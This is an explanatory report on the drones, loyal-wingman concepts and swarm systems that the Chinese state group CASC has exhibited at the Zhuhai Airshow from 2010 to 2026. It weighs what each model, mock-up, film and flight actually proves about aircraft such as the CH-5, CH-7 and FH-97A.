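# CASC's drones and autonomous systems at the Zhuhai Airshow, 2012 to 2026

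## What is CASC, and what does it bring to the Zhuhai Airshow?

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is a state-owned Chinese group that makes rockets, missiles, satellites and drones. Its best-known products are the Long March rockets and the Shenzhou crewed spacecraft. It shows its drones at the China International Aviation and Aerospace Exhibition, commonly called the Zhuhai Airshow, which normally takes place every two years in Zhuhai, Guangdong province. The sixteenth show opened on 7 December 2026 and runs until 13 December. Reports on it so far date from the run-up and the first day.

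To learn about CASC from these displays, readers need to know who made each exhibit and what form it took. Press reports often mix up the manufacturers.

### CASC and its drone makers

CASC grew out of the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of National Defense, which dates from 8 October 1956. It was later reorganized as a series of ministries and then as a larger corporation, and took its present form on 1 July 1999, according to China Daily's directory entry *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC)* (2019).

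Most of CASC's drones come from the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics (CAAA), a Beijing subsidiary also called the 11th Academy. CAAA develops the Caihong ("Rainbow") family, whose designations begin with CH. It is among China's largest manufacturers of military drones, according to *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026). Its main exhibits in 2026 are the CH-7 and CH-9. *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) also lists solar-powered aircraft and two low-cost designs for mass production.

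Aerospace Times Feihong Technology, a company under CASC's Ninth Academy, makes the Feihong (FH) drones, including the FH-97A combat aircraft. It also develops Hongshan, software for planning and controlling missions by many unmanned vehicles at once. Hongshan can manage ground vehicles and boats as well as drones, as Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*.

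Foreign buyers may see a third name, that of Aerospace Long-March International (ALIT), which handles exports. In 2012 ALIT's stand had a scale model of the CH-4 and leaflets for drones ranging from the man-portable CH-802 to the missile-armed CH-3A, so Flight Global (2012) described the CH-4 as ALIT's. The press can therefore attribute the same aircraft to the group, the academy or the exporter.

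### Exhibits that belong to other companies

People most easily confuse CASC with the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a separate state company. Their English names differ by one word, and CASIC traces itself to the same Fifth Academy, according to China Daily's *China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation Limited (CASIC)* (2019). The jet-powered WJ-600 drone is CASIC's, as Minnick (2010) reported in *Zhuhai Airshow Goes Unmanned*, but two years later Flight Global credited it to a "China Aerospace and Science Corporation (COSIC)", a name that fits neither company. CASIC still has its own unmanned section in 2026, with the WJ-700 series at its centre, according to *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展* (付, 2026).

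The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) makes the Wing Loong, which resembles the American Predator and competes with the Caihong drones. The static display at the 2012 show included a Wing Loong with two missiles under its wing, while the CH-4 appeared only as a model.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) is the company to follow for swarms, groups of unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another. At the 2016 show it disclosed a test with 67 small fixed-wing drones. UAS Vision's *China Demonstrates 67 Fixed-Wing UAV Cluster* describes the exhibit as a "test prototype" that validated a principle and beat a US Navy record of 50 aircraft. Popular Science's *China's New Fleet Of Drones* (2016) names Tsinghua University as CETC's partner. In June 2017 CETC announced a larger test, with 119 drones. The Global Times article *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国* (魏 and 马, 2017)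 says this broke the 67-drone record disclosed at the 2016 show, but doesn't name who set that record. *电科集团专家详解编队*, on the newspaper's website 环球网, attributes the 67-drone flight to CETC as well. Crediting that flight to CASC would add a flown swarm to CASC's record eight years before Hongshan's debut at the 2024 show.

The same mistake is possible in 2026. China Electronics, another state group, is showing equipment for mixed drone swarms for the first time, according to *聚焦第十六届中国航展丨“一展三区”全景展示 空天海陆全域联动* in PLA Daily (宋, 李 and 栾, 2026).

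### The show

At the first Zhuhai Airshow, in 1996, the best fighter that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Air Force (PLAAF) could bring was the J-8IIM. On the opening day in 2026, the PLAAF flew J-20A and J-35A stealth fighters. It also hosts the event with the Guangdong provincial government, and the city of Zhuhai organises it, as 张 and 孙 (2026) report in *第十六届珠海航展开幕 空军新型装备集中亮相*.

Growth has been steady. The figures below come from Minnick for 2010; a university newsletter, 清华大学航天航空学院's *航天航空学院 简报* (2016); and, for 2026, 宋 and colleagues and a Jiangsu newspaper report, 新华日报's *江苏“智造”闪耀蓝天* (2026).

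| Show | Exhibitors | Countries and regions | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | more than 600 | 35 | about 70 |
| 2016 | more than 700 | 42 | more than 130 |
| 2026 | more than 1,100 | nearly 50 | more than 170 at the main site |

The show has departed from its two-year schedule once, when the organisers postponed the 2020 edition during the COVID-19 pandemic. That edition ran from 28 September to 3 October 2021 (Wong, 2021).

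Drones appeared at Zhuhai long before the 2024 show, the first with a dedicated drone zone. The Pakistani newspaper The News linked the zone to the importance of drones in Ukraine and other wars. For 2026 the organisers have spread the event over three sites. Besides the main exhibition centre, Gaolan port has warships and unmanned boats, and the general aviation airport at Lianzhou has unmanned equipment and systems for shooting it down. *无人机与反无体系化展演平台将亮相珠海航展* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that 90 firms had signed up for Lianzhou by October, with 40 aircraft. The Lianzhou site is small, with about 6,000 square metres of halls against 135,000 at the main centre, and plenty of unmanned equipment is shown elsewhere. 宋 and colleagues report that unmanned machines make up nearly half of the equipment in the ground demonstrations.

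CASC has several audiences at the show. Representatives of more than 50 air forces attended the 2026 opening, and some of them buy. Chinese visitors also come, and Zhao describes the show as the only regular event where the public can see the country's military hardware up close, particularly export models. A drone on a company stand may therefore be for sale abroad without the PLA ever having ordered it. Foreign governments also watch the show. *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry* (Hsu, Murray and colleagues, 2013), a study for a US congressional commission, called it the primary showcase for Chinese drone developments. The study said that information from the show could be authoritative, since the event advertises central government endorsement, but that it included little about development schedules, PLA use or likely foreign buyers.

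### Four terms on the placards

A **MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone**, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, can watch an area for many hours and often carries weapons. The boundaries of the class are loose, and Hsu and colleagues point out that no classification of drones is widely accepted. Their Chinese example is the BZK-005, which can climb to 8,000 metres and fly for up to 40 hours. The CH-4 is also a MALE drone, while the CH-7 belongs to the high-altitude class above it.

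A **loyal wingman** is an unmanned combat aircraft that flies and fights alongside piloted fighters. The PLAAF applies the Chinese equivalent, "unmanned wingman", to its GJ-12, a stealth drone new to the show in 2026. The GJ-12's roles are to suppress air defences, help win control of the air and support ground troops, according to the China Youth Daily (中国青年报) report *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026). The GJ-12 is in the air force's display, and its presence there is not evidence about CASC's FH-97A.

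**Swarm.** The Chinese air force commentator Fu Qianshao explained to 魏 and 马 how a swarm differs from a group of drones that are merely in the air at the same time. Small four-rotor drones can hover, so a programmer can give each one a route in advance, and the group can draw patterns in the sky without communicating. Fixed-wing drones have to keep moving, so each one has to track its neighbours' positions and headings and adjust its own course to avoid hitting them. Fu argued that this is still only formation flying, and that to be of practical use as a swarm, the drones must also pool their sensor data, split around an obstacle and rejoin, close the gaps when some are lost, and regroup when the target or the threat changes.

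**Autonomy** is whatever part of a mission a machine carries out without a human directing each step. It comes in degrees, and a US Defense Department roadmap that 魏 and 马 cite divides autonomous control into ten levels, with the fully autonomous swarm at the top. A drone may find its own way to an area and still wait for a person to choose the target, so it helps to ask which steps the machine performs alone. A system's name is a poor guide to this. One system at the 2026 show is called the "unmanned autonomous platoon", but 中国青年报 describes a dozen or so people operating its hundred-odd air and ground vehicles from consoles, a ratio that doesn't show who decides to fire.

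### What an exhibit can prove

Pictures are the weakest evidence of what a drone can do. A large mural at the 2010 show, titled "Sea Defence System", showed the WJ-600 hitting an American destroyer and guiding truck-launched cruise missiles towards an American aircraft carrier. CASIC brought the scene back in 2012 with generic ships, according to Flight Global. Such a mural shows how the maker intends the drone to be used, or wants customers to imagine using it, but not whether the drone has ever found a ship at sea.

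Films are harder to judge because they can mix real footage with invented scenes. CETC's 2016 film showed drones flying in formation and searching an area, followed by a computer-generated sequence in which they hunted down a missile launcher in a city and dived into it. The film is evidence only of flight, since the attack was animated and the drones in the test were unarmed. But a promotional film can also be the first public sign of a real aircraft. The BZK-005 first appeared in an AVIC film at the 2006 show. By late 2009 there were photographs of it on a tarmac, and by 2013 Hsu and colleagues listed it as in service with the PLA.

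A scale model shows a drone's intended shape and some of its intended equipment, but not whether a full-size version exists. ALIT's 2012 model of the CH-4, for example, had four attachment points for weapons, a camera turret and what looked like a radar dome under the belly.

A mock-up is a full-size replica that cannot fly. It shows an aircraft's dimensions and how much room there is for fuel and weapons. A prototype is a test aircraft that its maker means to fly. The two may look identical to visitors, who depend on the maker's word or on outside evidence such as photographs of a flight. Wong described the CH-6 that CASC unveiled in 2021 as a prototype. In *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相*, the state radio reporters 吴, 符 and 杨 (2026) announced the FH-97A's first appearance at the show as a real aircraft, which implies that earlier visitors had seen only replicas or models of it. CAAA promised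 "full-scale operational units" of the CH-7 and CH-9. "Full-scale" rules out a small model, but "operational" could mean either that the aircraft can fly or that somebody's armed forces already use the type.

An aircraft in PLA service is much better evidence, because it shows that a customer took delivery, but it is weak evidence of performance. Experts cited by 吴 and colleagues say the WZ-8 reconnaissance drone in the 2026 static display can reach 20,000 metres and twice the speed of sound, but seeing it parked doesn't confirm either figure.

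A flying display proves that the machine flies. But spectators see it near a runway, in weather that suits the organisers, and learn little about its sensors, range or resistance to jamming. They also can't tell how much of the flying a person on the ground did. This is a serious limit for swarms because, by Fu's account of pre-programmed routes, a group of hovering drones could perform flawlessly without reacting to one another.

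### The 2010 show and the CH-3

The 2010 show is a convenient starting point because drones drew so much attention there. Minnick counted more than 25 models from Chinese companies, a record according to show officials. The count is a weak indicator of military strength because it includes both a 220-gram flapping-wing craft and an 800-kilogram reconnaissance and attack drone. Both were from ASN Technology, then the largest Chinese drone maker and the one with the most models on display. Minnick thought the designs from CASC and CASIC were more sophisticated.

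CASC's exhibit was the CH-3, which the company offered for battlefield reconnaissance, artillery fire correction, data relay and electronic warfare. CASC displayed it with two air-to-ground missiles similar in layout to the American Hellfire. A company official told Minnick that the CH-3 could be modified to carry small precision weapons, a more cautious claim than the display suggested. Nothing on the stand showed that a CH-3 had fired such a missile.

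By 2012 ALIT's leaflets included an armed version, the CH-3A, with a maximum take-off weight of 640 kilograms and an operating radius of 200 kilometres. Both figures are modest, and the radius would place it nearer to what Hsu and colleagues call a tactical drone than to a Reaper. Three drones flew in formation at a military parade in Pakistan in March 2017, and 魏 and 马 identify them as CH-3s that Pakistan had built under Chinese licence.

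## Which Caihong drones did CASC unveil, and what became of them?

The CH-3 was a light aircraft with a short range. CASC brought larger or faster Caihong drones to most later shows. The CH-4 was used in combat in Iraq, the CH-7 first flew seven years after it was first exhibited, and the CH-6 has no confirmed flight. The weights in the table come from the manufacturer or Chinese state media.

| Drone | Show | Form of exhibit | Maximum take-off weight | Later history |
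|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4 | 2012 | Scale model | 1,330 kg | Several export customers; Iraq flew it in combat |
| CH-5 | 2016 | Prototype | 3,300 kg | Production model flew in 2017; Algeria reportedly ordered six |
| CH-7 | 2018 | Mock-up | 13 tonnes, now 8 | CASC announced a first flight in December 2025 |
| CH-6 | 2021 | Prototype | 7,800 kg | No confirmed flight |
| CH-9 | 2026 | Full-size aircraft | 5 tonnes | On offer in three versions |

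### 2012 and 2014: the CH-4

The CH-4 model at the 2012 show had two AR-1 missiles and two FT-5 guided bombs under its wings, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese Aviation Industry launches CH-4 medium altitude long-endurance UAV at AirShow China* (2012). The article names two variants, the CH-4A and CH-4B. The CH-4A's missions were to include reconnaissance, target designation, electronic warfare and communications relay.

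The CH-4 had four attachment points, twice as many as the Wing Loong, and AIN's *Attack Helicopters, MALE UAV Debut at Airshow China* (2012) suggested it could be considered a "Reaper-class machine". That was generous, since a Reaper can weigh 4,760 kilograms and CASC researcher Chen Hongxin later gave the CH-4's maximum take-off weight as 1,330, in figures reported by Airforce Technology. The older and smaller American MQ-1 Predator is a fairer comparison, and on paper the CH-4 carries more and flies longer. Chen claimed a payload of 345 kilograms and an endurance of 38 hours, while Airforce Technology lists 204 kilograms and about a day for the Predator.

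There is little evidence of what CASC showed in 2014. Popular Science's *China Shows Off Its Growing Drone Fleet* (2014) covered unmanned aircraft from AVIC, CASIC, CETC and the arms maker Norinco but mentioned none from CASC. The defence publisher IHS Jane's photographed CASC's exhibit. According to a caption in its article on the next show, which a blog reposted as *CASC's CH-5 strike-capable UAV made its inaugural public appearance at* (2016), CASC showed the export version of the CH-4 in 2014, but it is unclear from the caption whether this was a model or an aircraft. CASC seems to have repeated its main exhibit that year, though a magazine's selection and a caption don't rule out something new and small.

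Iraq decided in 2014 to buy four CH-4s instead of the more expensive Predator, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. In December 2015 the Iraqi defence ministry released a video of a CH-4 variant firing a missile at Islamic State. Iraqi authorities later reported more than 260 CH-4 strikes with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. The video is good evidence that Iraq used the drone in combat, but the success rate is Iraq's own claim.

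Other buyers followed. AIN's *China Shows Off UAV Capabilities at Zhuhai* (2018) described Algeria as a recently confirmed operator. Dominguez reported in *Pakistan receives five CH-4 UAVs from China* that Pakistani trade records show ALIT, CASC's export company, delivered five CH-4s. Jordan had the CH-4B but gave it up, according to the database entry *CH-5 Rainbow*.

Caihong sales were substantial but smaller than some announcements implied. CSIS counts 181 Chinese drones sold abroad between 2008 and 2018, of which about 64 (35.4 per cent) were Caihongs. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2017 to buy 300 Chinese drones and to build a factory for the CH series. By the end of 2018, according to CSIS, it had bought only about 35 drones from all Chinese makers.

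### 2016: the CH-5 and the Reaper

The CH-5 had flown before the public saw it. On 30 August 2015, state television announced that it had "recently" made a 20-minute flight in Gansu province, according to Shephard Media's *China unveils ‘game-changing’ CH-5*. Earth Imaging Journal's *China's Largest Drone Makes Maiden Flight* (2015) dates the flight to 31 August, which must be wrong if television had reported it the day before. The month is secure, and The Diplomat's *China Publicly Displays New Killer Drone for 1st Time* (2016) also gives August 2015.

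At Zhuhai, CASC showed a CH-5 prototype that was 11 metres long, with a 21-metre wingspan and 16 missiles under its wings. Shi Wen, the chief designer of the Caihong series, said that it could do whatever the MQ-9 Reaper could and was better in "flight duration and operational efficiency". Army Recognition's *China unveils new CH-5 Rainbow-5 armed drone* (2016) reports that he also claimed an advantage in payload. The published figures support him on only one of these points. The CH-5 figures come from the IHS Jane's article and Army Recognition, and the Reaper figures from the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

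| | CH-5 | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 330 hp, heavy fuel | 900 hp, turboprop |
| Maximum take-off weight | 3,300 kg | 4,760 kg |
| Payload | 1,200 kg | 1,701 kg |
| Ceiling | 7,000 to 10,000 m | 15,240 m |
| Endurance | 60 hours | 27 hours (34 for the extended-range version) |

The engine explains much of the difference. The CH-5 has about half as much power per kilogram of take-off weight, and an aircraft needs power to climb and carry a load. CSIS also points to the engine, and adds that the low ceiling leaves the drone more exposed to anti-aircraft weapons.

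It is unclear how low the CH-5's ceiling is. A CASC official gave IHS Jane's "30,000 ft (7,000 m)", but 30,000 feet is about 9,100 metres. Shi gave 10 kilometres, which is still five kilometres below the Reaper's ceiling. CSIS may understate the CH-5's speed. It gives a maximum of 120 knots, or about 220 kilometres an hour, while the CASC official gave a loitering speed of 180 to 220 kilometres an hour and a maximum of more than 300.

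Shi's best argument for the CH-5 over the Reaper is its endurance, but he exaggerated the gap. He said the Reaper could stay up for only 14 to 15 hours and carry six missiles, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 27 hours and up to eight missiles. The CH-5's endurance also depends on its engine. With a petrol engine it can fly for 39 hours, and in 2015 the reported figure was just "more than 30". The 60-hour claim didn't specify a weapons load, so it isn't clear that an armed CH-5 could stay up that long. CASC was already promising a version that would fly for 120 hours.

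"Operational efficiency" is too vague to test unless it means price. CSIS estimates that a CH-5 costs 8 million dollars, half as much as a Reaper. For a customer watching lightly armed insurgents, a cheap drone with long endurance could be the better purchase. The CH-5 also shares its data link and control system with the CH-3 and CH-4. Shi presented this as a reason for existing customers to add it to their fleets.

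A production model of the CH-5 made its first flight in Hebei province in July 2017, and Shi said that his team had made "several modifications" since the debut, according to Air Recognition's *China's CH-5 UAV production model completes maiden flight* (2017). The payload was now 1,000 kilograms, compared with 1,200 at Zhuhai and 900 in earlier reports, all within about two years.

The CH-5 sold slowly, if at all. *China to export CH-5 drone* (Ziezulewicz, 2016) reported that China had granted an export licence by the time of the 2016 show and that, according to Shi, several countries wanted the drone. In January 2022, more than five years later, media reports said that Algeria had ordered six, which would make it the first customer. Delivery was due that March, but the aircraft did not appear in television footage of Algeria's military parade in July, according to Shephard Media's *TB2 makes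 inroads south of the Sahara*. An army can leave new equipment out of a parade, so this doesn't show that the order fell through. Lists of "Rainbow" operators are little help here, because they usually cover the whole family and most of the countries on them fly the older types.

### 2018: a stealth drone with a date

Unlike the earlier Caihongs, the CH-7 was a jet-powered flying wing, an aircraft with no separate fuselage or tail, and its shape was meant to make it harder to detect by radar. CASC described it as a strike aircraft for penetrating deep into defended airspace. Trevithick (2026) points out in *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow* that its outline closely resembled that of the X-47B, an experimental American naval drone. He calls the 2018 exhibit a full-scale mock-up in one passage and a scale model in another.

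According to CASC's published figures, the CH-7 would have a wingspan of 22 metres, a take-off weight of 13 tonnes and a payload of 2 tonnes, and would fly at more than 800 kilometres an hour and at an altitude of 13,000 metres. A company video that AIN saw at the show gave 2019 for the first flight and 2022 for the start of production. Shephard Media's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* gives late 2019 for the flight and quotes Shi as "convinced" that clients would quickly make contact. The CH-7 missed both dates and has no known buyer.

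### 2021: the CH-6 and CH-817

CASC unveiled another jet, the CH-6, while the CH-7 was running late. The CH-6 has a conventional layout, with a T-shaped tail and two turbofan engines in pods, and is designed to do a MALE drone's work at much higher speed. Most public information about it comes from Wong (2021), in *Airshow China 2021*. Development began in June 2019, the design passed its last major review in December 2020, and CAAA finished building the prototype in July 2021, about two months before the 2021 show.

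The CH-6 trades payload and endurance for speed. The strike version carries 450 kilograms for 18 hours, and the reconnaissance version carries 120 kilograms for 21 hours. The CH-6 is more than twice as heavy as the CH-5 but carries less than half the load for about a third of the time. A buyer would have to place a very high value on arriving quickly or having a better chance of escaping.

A company spokesperson told Wong that ground testing and the first flight would take place in October 2022. The flight has not been confirmed, and Deng does not list the CH-6 among the highlights of CASC's 2026 display. The CH-6 may have flown without publicity, as military prototypes sometimes do, or CASC may have dropped it in favour of other designs.

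The much smaller CH-817, new at the same show, weighs 850 grams, folds to fit in a backpack and flies for 15 minutes on two rotors, one above the other. Soldiers would use it to scout towns or mountainsides. Wong reports that it can instead carry a small fragmentation charge, for use as an anti-personnel weapon.

### 2022 and 2024: a new CH-7, and an air force drone

CASC brought a redesigned CH-7 to the 2022 show, again as a model. The wingspan had grown to 26 metres, the wingtips had a sharper angle and the hump over the engine was longer. These were large changes for an aircraft that was due to enter production that year.

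The CH-7's role changed too. By 2024 CASC was calling it a tactical surveillance aircraft that could also listen in on enemy electronics and jam them, according to Kadidal, in *China's CH-7 stealth UAV conducts maiden flight*. However, the array of air-to-surface weapons displayed in front of the aircraft suggested a bomber.

Kadidal and Trevithick both call the 2024 exhibit a mock-up, while Zhao writes that "the drone" was on display at previous shows, without distinguishing between replicas and aircraft. The evidence favors a mock-up, because Kadidal and Trevithick use that specific term and the first flight was still a year away. The flight date alone isn't conclusive, since a maker can exhibit a real prototype before it flies.

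In 2024, the PLAAF showed an armed reconnaissance drone in PLA markings, away from CASC's stand and without a designation. In *PLA Air Force showcases new reconnaissance-strike UCAV*, Kadidal noted that it looked similar to CASC's CH-9, a turboprop relative of the CH-5. If it was a CH-9, CASC had won a Chinese air force order for its newest large drone.

The unnamed drone that the PLAAF showed in 2024 was probably a GJ-3B. The PLAAF is displaying the GJ-3B and the related GJ-3A at the 2026 show, and the 2024 drone had a five-bladed propeller like the GJ-3B's. 中国青年报 lists the GJ-3's equipment as optical sensors, an imaging radar and communications reconnaissance gear, almost the same list that the PLAAF gave for the 2024 drone. 吴 and colleagues report that both GJ-3s are new to the show, but the designation would be new even if the PLAAF had brought a GJ-3B in 2024 without naming it.

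This doesn't show that CASC makes the GJ-3. The commentator Fu Qianshao told 吴 and colleagues that the GJ-3A has a three-bladed propeller and the GJ-3B has a more powerful engine and more antennas. The propeller on AVIC's Wing Loong-2 also has three blades, so if the GJ-3A and GJ-3B share an airframe, it could as easily come from AVIC as from CASC. Resemblance is weak evidence, because large armed drones with a propeller at the back tend to look alike. Until someone names the manufacturer, the GJ-3 shouldn't count as a CH-9 sale.

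### 2026: the CH-7 after its first flight

CASC announced on 15 December 2025 that a CH-7 prototype had "recently" flown from an airfield in northwest China, and state media published footage. The flight came about six years after the date given in the 2018 video. CASC representative Li Jianhua said the drone's greater number of critical technologies made testing harder. The first flight was meant to check the basic design, so it provides little information about the drone's sensors or how well it avoids radar.

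The figures have changed a lot over the eight years. The 2018 figures come from AIN and Shephard Media, and the later ones from Trevithick and Zhao.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 22 m | 26 m | 27.3 m |
| Maximum take-off weight | 13 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| Top speed | Mach 0.75 | 926 km/h | Mach 0.75 |
| Altitude | 13,000 m | not given | 16,000 m |
| Endurance | not given | up to 15 hours | up to 16 hours |

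The wings are now longer and the aircraft is almost 40 per cent lighter. Long wings on a light aircraft suit the slow, high flight that a reconnaissance drone needs, while the lower weight leaves less capacity for bombs. The published figures therefore fit the change of role, but all of them are provisional and none has been independently measured.

CASC still intends the CH-7 to support strikes. Its engineer Wen Xi told Zhao that the drone can get through air defences or loiter at their edge, find valuable targets with radar and electronic sensors, and pass their positions to long-range weapons. It would "eventually" carry munitions itself. Trevithick thinks this targeting role would matter most at sea, where the drone could track ships far out in the Pacific.

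It is less certain whether the CH-7 parked at Zhuhai is a real aircraft. 中华网's *珠海航展三型隐身无人机同台有何意味* (2026) says that it is, in line with CAAA's promise of a "full-scale operational unit", but Trevithick could not confirm this from the pictures available before the opening. The exhibit has grey military paint like the earlier scale models, whereas the flying prototypes seen so far had yellow protective coatings. Painting a prototype for a show is easy, so the colour is only a reason for caution. The number of CH-7s in existence is also unknown.

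### The CH-9 and the cheaper drones

The CH-9 deals with the CH-5's main weakness by replacing its engine with a turboprop. At 5 tonnes, it is slightly heavier than a Reaper. CASC offers three versions: one for patrolling at sea and detecting underwater objects, one for striking ground targets from a distance, and one for fighting other aircraft. The last is the most surprising, because a large propeller-driven drone would be at a severe disadvantage against a fighter. 黄 and 于 (2026), in *超3000件防务装备、468项兵器重器“集结”！直击2026年珠海航展*, repeat the claim that the CH-9 can take a direct part in the fight for control of the air, but hunting other drones or helicopters seems a more realistic use. CASC has not published evidence of the CH-9 shooting anything down.

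The weapons load reported for the CH-9 looks wrong, or at least incomplete. Zhao gives the drone nine attachment points and a total of 490 kilograms of weapons, including torpedoes and anti-ship missiles, an average of 54 kilograms per point. The lighter CH-5 was supposed to carry about 1,000 kilograms under its wings, and Deng reports that the CH-9 has a significantly larger payload than the CH-5. Perhaps 490 kilograms is the load for the longest flights, which Zhao puts at 40 hours and 11,500 kilometres, and the CH-9 can carry more on shorter ones. Zhao, however, presents it as the limit.

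CASC is going in the opposite direction with its two low-cost designs, the CH-1B and CH-1C. The CH-1B is slower than the CH-1C but stays up longer. The designer Zhang Yantai presented them as a pair in 新京报's *彩虹家族亮相珠海航展！彩虹-9、彩虹-1B/C高低搭配* (2026), and said that CASC, as part of the "national team", ought to make the full range of drones. 黄 and 于 report that the two give future swarms more tactical options, but even a drone cheap enough for a swarm still needs the software to fly in one.

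CAAA is also showing aircraft for civilian work. The YH-1000 and the tiltrotor YH-500V carry cargo, and Zhang described the YH-500V as a vehicle for the "last kilometre" of deliveries. The solar-powered CHT-80 has an eight-metre wingspan and should stay up for days at low and medium altitudes to relay emergency communications or survey land.

The larger CHT-7 is the most ambitious of these drones and the least proven. CASC has brought only a model of it to Zhuhai. It is supposed to fly above 20,000 metres for about a month at a time, monitoring the sea or relaying signals like a satellite that can be moved to where it is needed. Xia Chengzi of CASC told 吴 and colleagues that in wartime it could restore lost communications and check the damage after a missile strike. To stay up for a month, it would have to store enough energy each day to fly through the night, in an airframe light enough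 for very thin air.

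## What has CASC shown of loyal wingmen, swarms and autonomous control?

CASC sells most Caihong drones as single aircraft, each with its own ground crew. Feihong supplies most of CASC's exhibits of drones that would fly beside a piloted fighter or coordinate with one another. Its combat drone took about five years to get from a mock-up to a runway.

### The FH-97 at four shows

Feihong unveiled the FH-97 in 2021 as a mock-up with swept wings, a V-shaped tail and an air intake on its back. Kirton's *China unveils 'loyal wingman' armed drone concept* called it nearly identical to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a low-cost American stealth drone that first flew in 2019. Wu Wei, a Feihong representative, said the FH-97 could carry different weapons, operate in swarms and conduct electronic warfare, but gave no specifics. A CASC film showed the FH-97 releasing FH-901 loitering munitions, small drones that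 circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

Feihong described the FH-97 in more modest terms than the headlines. Liang lists its jobs as reconnaissance, checking target positions, correcting artillery fire and assessing damage, none of which needs a fighter alongside. The drone's resemblance to the Valkyrie seems to be a big reason it was labelled a "loyal wingman" in 2021.

In 2022 Feihong itself used the label "loyal wingman" for the FH-97A, which it brought to that year's show. With side intakes, exposed exhausts and a downward-slanting nose, the drone now resembled the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a loyal wingman from Boeing's Australian subsidiary, according to TWZ's *Clone Of Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Displayed By China* (2022). In an interview relayed by DefenseMirror's *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* (2022), chief designer Deng Shuai said the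 changes reflected a move from ground attack towards air combat. The main optical sensor had moved from under the fuselage to the top, where it was better placed to spot aircraft than tanks. The new weapons bay would hold eight small air-to-air missiles.

Deng described several ways the drone could work with a fighter, whose pilot would become more of a commander. The drone could fly ahead, find an enemy aircraft and send back the data needed to aim a missile, so that the pilot could shoot first. It could approach air defences and jam them while the fighter got through. It could also carry extra missiles, which is why Deng called it an "ammunition depot".

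Deng said fighters would need no modification for this because the drone's data link used several frequency bands and was compatible with aircraft already in service. Even if the radio needs no changes, a pilot also needs some way to give the drone orders and see what it has found. Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, expects the second crew member of the J-20S, the two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter, to do this with help from AI.

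The FH-97A returned in 2024, still as a model. NextGenDefense, a military news site, presented it as new and reported that it could accompany a J-20 or lead a swarm of smaller drones. Aita also dates its debut to 2024, but it first appeared in 2022. He reports that the exhibit carried a PL-15, which has a much longer range than the small missiles shown in 2022.

A drone with one intake on top then appeared at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Aita thought it kept the outer shape of the FH-97 series. But nobody has established that it was an FH-97, and 吴 and colleagues report that one of the parade's mystery drones was the air force's GJ-12. The parade therefore isn't evidence that the FH-97 had entered service.

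The 2026 exhibit is a full-size aircraft, and photographs from the Chinese internet show an FH-97A taking off from a runway. Newdick (2026) points out in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* that it lacks most of the features Deng described in 2022 and looks more like the 2021 mock-up. He suggests that the older shape may have been more mature or cheaper to build, and that the Ghost Bat lookalike could still be in development. CASC's Li Bo told state radio that the aircraft can both fight for control of the air and attack the ground, which would mean that air combat did not require the 2022 layout.

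The weapons have changed as often as the shape. Deng was stressing air combat in 2022, but Feihong displayed its mock-up with FT-8 and FT-9 munitions and the FH-901, as a photograph in Altair's *Zhuhai 2022* (2022) shows.

| Show | Exhibit | Role described | Weapons shown or described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FH-97 mock-up | Reconnaissance and attack | FH-901 loitering munitions |
| 2022 | FH-97A models | Air combat beside a fighter | Eight small air-to-air missiles; FT-8, FT-9 and FH-901 |
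| 2024 | FH-97A model | Wingman or leader of a swarm | PL-15 air-to-air missile |
| 2026 | Full-size FH-97A | Air combat and ground attack | Interchangeable air-to-air missiles and bombs |

Photographs from the 2026 airshow also show PLAAF insignia on the drone's fuselage. Newdick thinks the markings, if authentic, could mean the air force is evaluating the drone. They are weaker evidence than the GJ-12's place in the air force's own display, since a manufacturer can paint an insignia on an aircraft it hopes to sell.

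### Did Feihong copy the design?

The best evidence of copying is that Feihong showed a drone that looked almost identical to the Valkyrie in 2021 and one that looked almost identical to the Ghost Bat in 2022. If the requirements had determined the shape, it shouldn't have changed so much in a year. Deng's turn towards air combat could explain why the sensor moved, but hardly why the nose resembles the Ghost Bat's.

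Critics also point to China's record of building aircraft that resemble foreign ones. Domino Theory, a website that covered the 2022 show, lists examples, beginning with the J-11B fighter, which resembles the Russian Su-27. The J-11B is a weak precedent here because China had bought Su-27s and negotiated a licence to assemble more, whereas nothing suggests that Feihong had a Valkyrie to study.

Similar requirements push designers towards similar shapes. Slanted sides and tails reflect radar waves away from the radar that sent them, and the fuselage hides a top-mounted intake from radars on the ground. India's Warrior and Russia's Grom also look much like the Valkyrie, according to TWZ's *China Is Cloning Kratos’ XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Concept (Updated)*. But their designers could also have been looking at the Valkyrie, so the two aircraft aren't clear examples of designers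 arriving at this shape independently.

A better example is the American YFQ-42A, which Newdick says looks a lot like the FH-97. It first flew in August 2025, almost four years after Feihong showed the FH-97 mock-up, so Feihong can't have copied the layout from it. Few people would claim that the Americans copied Feihong either.

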